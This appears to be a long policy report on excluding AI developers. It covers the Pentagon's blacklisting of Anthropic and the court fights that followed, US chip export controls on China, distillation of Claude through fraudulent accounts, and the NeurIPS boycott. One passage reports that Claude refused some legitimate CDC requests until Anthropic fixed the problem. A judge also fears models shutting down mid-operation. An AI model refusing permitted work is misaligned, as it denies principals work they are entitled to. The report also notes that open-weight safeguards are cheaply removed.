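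In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of millions of people and use AI to profile each one.

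The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in its operations. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable but no vendor would hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. The department also denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD.

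The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should decide. If the law already forbids everything Anthropic feared, the company's two limits would have barely restricted the military. If the law has gaps, "all lawful uses" would let the military use Claude for some of the things Anthropic feared. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that elected governments, not companies, should fill those gaps, and that officers can't stop to interpret a supplier's terms during an operation. But a buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually switch to another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do so.

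### What the government barred

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

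Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

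Hegseth's order to contractors was a secondary penalty, which Lin later called a "secondary boycott". It went much further than the formal designation of 3 March, which barred Anthropic from contracts for national security systems, including as a subcontractor. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban.

Contractors still had reason to obey, because even a small chance of losing Pentagon work could outweigh the cost of replacing Claude. Banks faced a similar choice when business with Iran put their dollar business at risk. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions, and several law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

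The government softened its position in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the department told them not to.

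### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The results conflict.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
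| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |

Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The Washington court let the second designation stand while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

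In August Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. She also found that the 2010 law targets covert sabotage by an adversary, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government was expected to appeal.

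The Washington judges reached the opposite conclusion about the 2018 law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's view that the Pentagon had "ample support".

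The judges may have been considering different dangers as well as different laws. Lin had undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not alter or shut off a model once the military had installed it. But a model can also refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

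Under the rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its sensitive systems but cannot make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026) expects it to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

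### How quickly rivals took the work

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems a few days earlier. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors, so he knew he could replace the company.

OpenAI's terms look surprisingly similar to what Anthropic wanted. The company said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and involve staff with security clearances. A few days later, after public criticism, it added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans.

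OpenAI differed from Anthropic mainly in accepting "all lawful purposes" and tying its limits largely to existing law and policy. For example, its models could not direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. If the Pentagon changed that policy, the limit might change too, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that did not depend on the law. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI replied to such criticism that it had more ways to enforce its limits than Anthropic, which it said relied mainly on its usage policy.

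Signing a contract with a new supplier was faster than replacing the old one. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth told Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. New models also had to pass security tests before the military could use them.

Anthropic soon had a model that was harder to replace. On 7 April it announced Mythos, which it offered to selected organisations for finding and fixing security flaws. Ten days later, Amodei discussed collaborating on Mythos with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began using the model around then. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court in Washington. Mythos had raised *g*, the gain from dealing with the target, even for parts of the government that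 had excluded Anthropic.

### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic told Lin that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That forecast assumed the measures would stay in force, but Lin suspended most of them after 27 days. Defense News reports that by September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions. Anthropic made both claims while trying to prove harm in court.

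The specific losses listed in the district court's order are smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Federal agencies including the Treasury and the State Department cut Anthropic off, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told Anthropic to stop work. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that nobody had yet terminated its federal contracts. Lin thought this showed only that her injunction was working.

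The Pentagon agreement mattered too little to Anthropic's finances for its loss to contain the company. It was worth at most $100 million a year, less than the roughly $109 million a day that Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. The order to contractors was the more serious threat, because losing every customer that also works for the Pentagon might have slowed Anthropic considerably.

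### Downloads, sign-ups and the ChatGPT boycott

On 28 February, the day after Trump's post, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic said daily sign-ups set a new record every day that week. Sensor Tower, an app analytics company, estimated that Americans deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. The timing makes it very likely that the exclusion briefly increased public support for Anthropic, although people may have been reacting as much to OpenAI's deal.

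A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and soon claimed 1.5 million supporters. That total included people who had signed up on its website or shared its messages, so the number of cancellations is unknown. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even 1.5 million departures would have been about one in 600 users. The campaign began before the Pentagon dispute, partly to protest a donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Trump.

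The rally accounts for little of Anthropic's revenue growth. Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to more than $30 billion in early April. If a million people had responded to the dispute by subscribing at $20 a month, they would have added $240 million a year, or 1.5% of that increase. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, and demand for its coding tools was already growing quickly. The company had also released a new model in early February and run a Super Bowl advertisement mocking the arrival of adverts in ChatGPT. Before the government excluded Anthropic, Claude had already spent much of February among the 20 most downloaded apps.

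### What Anthropic changed and what it kept

Anthropic made its main concessions in the contract talks, before Hegseth threatened to designate it. It kept the two remaining limits afterwards. When it lost in Washington in September, it still maintained that AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

Anthropic's relations with the government improved. Amodei apologised for the tone of the leaked memo, and the company gave its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side". Michael responded the next day that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Lutnick may have been referring to demands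 from other parts of the government, since the Pentagon had not obtained the terms it wanted.

The Pentagon also gave Anthropic a weak incentive to concede. Hegseth called his decision final, and the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed. Lin concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. Apple, by contrast, told Parler what changes would get it back into the app store. Michael's email of 4 March suggests a deal was still possible in private, but a target has less reason to concede if it can't tell whether conceding will end the exclusion.

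### Rivals' employees take Anthropic's side

In March, 38 employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in a brief to the San Francisco court. They warned that punishing the company would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how AI could cause catastrophic harm. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a similar brief in Washington as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

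OpenAI said publicly that the government should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but it took the Pentagon work. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allowed any lawful government use. If OpenAI and Google had refused to offer the Pentagon better terms than Anthropic did, Hegseth would have had far fewer alternatives. But each company would have had to trust the other and xAI to refuse as well.

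The employees had less to lose than their employers and less power over the outcome. Researchers are scarce, so they have bargaining power when they threaten to leave, but they don't withhold their labour by supporting a court brief.

### One buyer compared with a pact

The Pentagon did not need partners to exclude Anthropic, so the case can't show whether competing companies would keep to a pact. It does show that keeping even one organisation united can be difficult, since the NSA reportedly wanted Mythos, and Lutnick and Michael publicly disagreed. A pact of private companies would also face different legal limits, because the First Amendment restrains the government. A developer shunned by its competitors for its views could not use the argument that succeeded in San Francisco.

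The exclusion may have affected other developers more than Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and a developer deciding how strictly to limit military use now knows that the Pentagon might exclude it for refusing. But Hegseth had said other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns, so the threat may not have changed their behaviour.

The Pentagon also withheld revenue, whereas most proposed pacts against AI developers would withhold chips, computing power or investment. A developer can replace one customer more easily than its main suppliers. Read literally, Hegseth's order to contractors would have cut Anthropic off from its main suppliers too, because Amazon and Google sell services to the military and provide much of the computing power Anthropic rents. The government never enforced the order that way, and both companies kept supplying Anthropic.

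## Denying chips and models to Chinese AI developers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers can't easily get equally good chips elsewhere. American AI companies have also refused to let Chinese firms use their models. These restrictions apply to China's whole AI industry, regardless of how careful any particular company is.

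### Why chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips on which developers train large models. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and very few other companies can make chips as advanced. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. American and Japanese firms make many of the other machines in a chip factory. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from two South Korean companies and one American one.

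The United States can control much of this chain without owning it. Its *foreign direct product rule* applies American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology or machines. TSMC uses American machines, so it needs the US government's permission to make advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer.

The stated aim has been strategic rivalry more than safety. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the latest rule from the Commerce Department's export office, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers, some of which also worry AI safety researchers. But American developers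 keep their access to chips even if they are careless, while Chinese developers can't gain access by testing their models more carefully. The controls therefore aim at containment, and no concession by a Chinese developer would get them lifted.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for top AI chips and for machines that make advanced chips | Tighter |
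| October 2023 | Wider definition catches chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 more companies blacklisted | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but dropped in May |
| April 2025 | Licence for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales to resume | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | Looser |
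| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

The first rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China without a licence. A year later the Commerce Department removed link speed from the criteria, which brought both chips under the rule. It also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the processing power of its H100 but kept fast memory, which made it better suited to running models than to training them.

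Commercial pressure helped bring about each loosening. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chip exports to many more countries, but the government abandoned it after protests from industry and allies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The H20 licence requirement left Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, and the government reversed course in July 2025. The next month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

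In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. Under conditions in the Federal Register, a chipmaker can ship China at most half as much of a product as it ships to American users, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government also raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at that time. Chips bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, so the tariff let the government collect its share.

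Governments leading an exclusion pact usually have to penalise members for trading with the target, but here the leader took a cut of the trade. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older "Hopper" chips to China in one quarter of 2026, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). If the 25% applied to the full amount, the government earned about $600 million. By 18 November Nvidia had stopped the shipments, although it still had permission.

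### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The October 2022 rules stopped American firms from selling China the machines for its most advanced factories. Dutch and Japanese competitors could have taken that business, which would have cost the American firms sales without containing China. ASML had never shipped China an EUV machine, because the Dutch government had withheld a licence since 2019 under American pressure. But the company's older machines can also make fairly advanced chips, though with more steps and more waste.

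The three governments agreed on common limits in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced of ASML's older machines in September. Chinese factories stocked up in the meantime and kept buying what remained legal. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024.

The United States could also impose a secondary penalty by extending the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese machines. When it extended the rule to more foreign equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries because they had adopted their own controls. The exemption gave them a reason to keep those controls. It also left each government to decide which machines and repairs to allow, so American firms kept complaining that their foreign rivals faced looser rules.

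### Renting what one can't buy

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in another country. Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*.

American officials tried a narrower remedy first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates, a requirement dating from November 2023. Quartz (2026) linked the reminder to Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia. The guidance did not settle what happened when a data centre with non-Chinese owners rented chips to Chinese customers.

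The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers those rentals. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s, so that cluster would be 2.7 times the limit.

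The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked so that they work as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Training a large model on them would be hard, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they could still run models for customers. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media. The same chips can recommend videos or train a language model, so operators will have to check how customers use them.

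Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the exporter files reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. This secondary penalty on whole countries is stronger than the threats to individual banks that the United States has used against Russia and Iran.

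The rule came out of a fight inside the government. According to its official announcement, it was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pressed for action on Megaspeed for months. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that officials were preparing for Beijing to respond.

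A scandal had weakened Huang, the main opponent of tighter rules. He resigned from Nvidia in November while its board investigated claims that he had been romantically involved with a former Megaspeed executive, whom unnamed American officials accused of spying for China. Beijing called the spying allegations "entirely groundless", according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Before he left, Huang argued that American companies could hold back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad.

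Several bills in Congress would make it harder for a president to loosen the controls just by changing departmental policy, for instance to sell more chips as part of a trade deal. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate remote use of controlled technology. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the same month, would let Congress block individual chip sales to China as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location.

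### How many chips China has

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. In a 2025 study of known AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that 75% of total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The study covered only a small part of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese owners have reason to hide theirs. China would not have had an equal share even without the controls, because American companies were also spending much more.

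Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, hasn't closed the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the chips Huawei made would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Both men favoured strict controls or had to defend them, and others expected Huawei to produce more. But Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia even if it produced several times as much as McGuire estimated.

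TSMC, the manufacturer in the coalition with the most power to enforce the controls, unknowingly supplied Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips, for customers that hid Huawei's involvement. Huawei's later design uses two of these pieces per chip, so they would be enough for about a million chips, several times what Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year. TSMC stopped supplying the suspected intermediary after the discovery.

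Chinese developers also get chips from smugglers. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the trade is secret, but the median is close to Kessler's figure for Huawei's annual output. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of moving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China legally.

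Chips have been scarce in China, but smuggling, rental and periods of legal sale have eased the shortage. The controls seem to have limited how much computing power Chinese companies have, though the size of the effect depends on what they would otherwise have bought.

### Why a large shortage makes a small gap

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the chip figures suggest. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

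A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose that new chips and better methods together multiply what every developer can do tenfold each year. A developer with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power then reaches the leader's present level after

log *k* / log 10 years

With a fifth of the computing power, China would lag by 0.7 years, or about eight months. With a tenth, it would lag by 12 months, so halving its computing power would add less than four months. A chip shortage causes a shorter delay when the whole field is advancing faster.

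A lag of a few months can still matter to a government that expects a decisive advance within that time. A chip shortage also limits how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve, and comparing the best models doesn't measure either effect.

In cybersecurity, the lag has protected less than many expected. In September 2026, an American frontier developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee and the House committee on China, which investigated Chinese models jointly, conclude that no one can still assume these models are safely six months behind in such areas.

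Five months is not much less than six, and the more important difference is that Anthropic restricted its model while Zhipu published its model's weights. The committees say that anyone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing power. Zhipu has also been on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, since January 2025, so excluding it directly did not stop it from building the model. Controls like these would give a short delay to pact members who worry about what anyone could do with a dangerous model, and not only about who gets it first.

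### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 convinced many people that the controls had failed. The company released a model that reasoned about as well as one of OpenAI's best, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek had reported that training the underlying V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on its 2,048 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at rental prices.

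Export controls may have strengthened DeepSeek by making chips scarce and so pushing its engineers towards more efficient methods. The engineers wrote software that let the chips calculate while they exchanged data, which made up for the slow links Nvidia had built into the H800. They also designed the model so that only a small part of it processed each word.

On the other reading, the controls had hardly begun to affect DeepSeek. It could buy H800s legally until October 2023, and its parent company had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100s before the first controls. The $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the chips, staff or earlier experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. American developers could also copy DeepSeek's published methods and use them with more chips.

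The second reading explains more of the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. But the two readings are partly compatible, because a shortage can both slow a developer and lead it to use chips more efficiently. To tell which effect was larger, we would need to know what the same engineers would have built with unlimited H100s.

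### What happened to the companies

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how export controls affect firms, although it covers controls on Chinese companies generally, not just AI developers. It compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had blacklisted with other American suppliers. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some who weren't blacklisted. They also lost about $130 billion in market value in total, and their profits, bank lending and employment fell. The study found no sign that they had replaced the lost customers with ones in the US or friendly countries.

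Those costs explain why companies such as Nvidia lobby so hard, but they are weaker evidence of how exclusion affects China. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, a study of patents by Han, Jiang and Mei, found that Chinese firms in fields where the two countries' technologies had diverged filed more patents but were less productive and worth less. That would be consistent with China responding to exclusion by inventing substitutes for things it used to buy. However, the divergence had many causes besides export controls, and subsidies for filing patents can also increase their number.

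### Self-reliance and retaliation

China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. As with India's nuclear programme, exclusion strengthened an existing policy. In May 2024 the government created a third round of the fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than the first two rounds combined. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made working chips. Mulder's argument that fear of a blockade drove interwar Germany to seek self-sufficiency seems to apply to China too, except that China has not turned to conquest.

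The Chinese government also began to refuse chips that the US would sell. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Two weeks later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and they discouraged companies from buying the chip. In September they told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, and by November they required data centres with state funding to use domestic chips. They held up the first H200s in January 2026 before approving some purchases. A guaranteed market may help Huawei improve its chips while setting back the Chinese developers who have to use them.

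Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who expect the latest pressure to speed up China's switch to domestic chips. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, so it has an interest in making the controls look futile. But American supporters of looser controls, including Huang, have made a similar argument, and Beijing's orders to buy domestic chips give it some support.

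China has a chokepoint of its own, since it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in motors, weapons and some chipmaking machines. In December 2024, one day after new American controls on memory chips, it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two other metals used in electronics. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. It was responding to Trump's tariffs rather than to chip controls, but the requirement changed American chip policy. Car factories ran short of magnets within weeks, and Lutnick said that the American government had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 as part of a deal to restore the supply of magnets.

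The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced that some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths would need a Chinese licence, a rule that copied the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later each government suspended its new measure for a year. A target that controls a chokepoint can thus win concessions from the members of a pact. No AI company could retaliate on that scale, but states that form a pact against China have to expect it.

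### Refusing access to models

American developers also keep their models from Chinese users. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and within days Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies were offering free credit to developers who switched. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere in the world more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries. Anthropic estimated the cost at several hundred million dollars in revenue. The ban denied these customers little, because they could use a Chinese model or another competitor's.

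Denying access to a model is harder when the target wants to copy it and not just use it. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a single account might not look unusual.

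OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect such copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that they do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. If one company can warn the others about a suspicious network, the copier can't simply use the same method on another company. The companies had already forbidden distillation in their terms of service, so each was protecting its own product. They gain from cooperating, whereas cloud providers would not gain from turning down a large customer.

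The House committees argue that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, chip controls leave open a cheaper way to catch up, and Chinese developers would fall further behind if American companies could stop the extraction. But the committees want stronger measures against Chinese AI, which gives them a reason to emphasize copying. Copying also can't explain a Chinese model doing something no American model has done, and DeepSeek's published engineering shows that Chinese developers have ideas of their own.

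### Chinese models inside American companies

American companies are adopting Chinese models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and others publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. These substitute for the models American developers withhold from China, and compete with American models in the United States. The committees found that American businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best models, and that no American open-weight model matched them at the price.

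IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months. The maker of the coding tool Cursor also used Chinese models, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

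Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Since they run the models on computers in the United States, they send little or no user data to China. A pact usually withholds money or goods from its target, but a company that downloads a free model provides neither, so there is no payment for members to cut off or investigators to trace. Another company may also build the model into its own product under a different name.

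The committees fear that Chinese developers will impose tougher terms once American companies depend on their models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but they can withhold their next model. The committees' two chairmen called for a national effort to build American open-weight models, which would give companies an alternative. Without an alternative, a ban on Chinese models would burden American firms that have done nothing wrong.

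### The NeurIPS boycott

In March 2026 Chinese scientists organised an exclusion of their own, a boycott of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A California-based foundation runs NeurIPS, one of the most important meetings in AI research. On 23 March its handbook for authors linked to a US government search tool that covers many kinds of sanctions, and indicated that the conference would not accept papers from the institutions listed there. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected. Earlier conferences had barred only people and organisations on a narrower Treasury list, often used against militants and drug traffickers.

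The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by asking Chinese computer scientists not to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it, and threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues unless the organisers corrected the mistake, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars' attendance and would no longer count papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its own projects.

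Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS reversed the policy the same day, soon after that statement. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. It restored the narrower restriction.

The boycott covered a large share of the conference's contributors. Chinese institutions presented more papers there than American ones in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The conference also relies on volunteers to review more than 20,000 submissions. Researchers outside China objected too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review papers the day before the reversal.

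As with KAIST, NeurIPS gave in within days and conceded little, because the law didn't require the wider ban and NeurIPS says it never wanted one. The organisers might have corrected the link without a boycott, though probably not as quickly.

The boycott of KAIST ended once the university gave its assurance, but the association kept its measures after the apology. It had named no condition, while the China Computer Federation had made its threat conditional on a correction. One researcher told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look politically incorrect and harm their careers. National scientific bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive. The original rule lasted four days, but it gave a new argument to people who wanted a separate Chinese system.

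Not all Chinese researchers have left. The conference in Sydney invited Liu Tie-Yan, head of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, to give one of its main talks on 8 December. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes Liu as the first serving member of a mainland Chinese university or research institute to be invited to give one.

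## A pact among AI companies and the law on group boycotts

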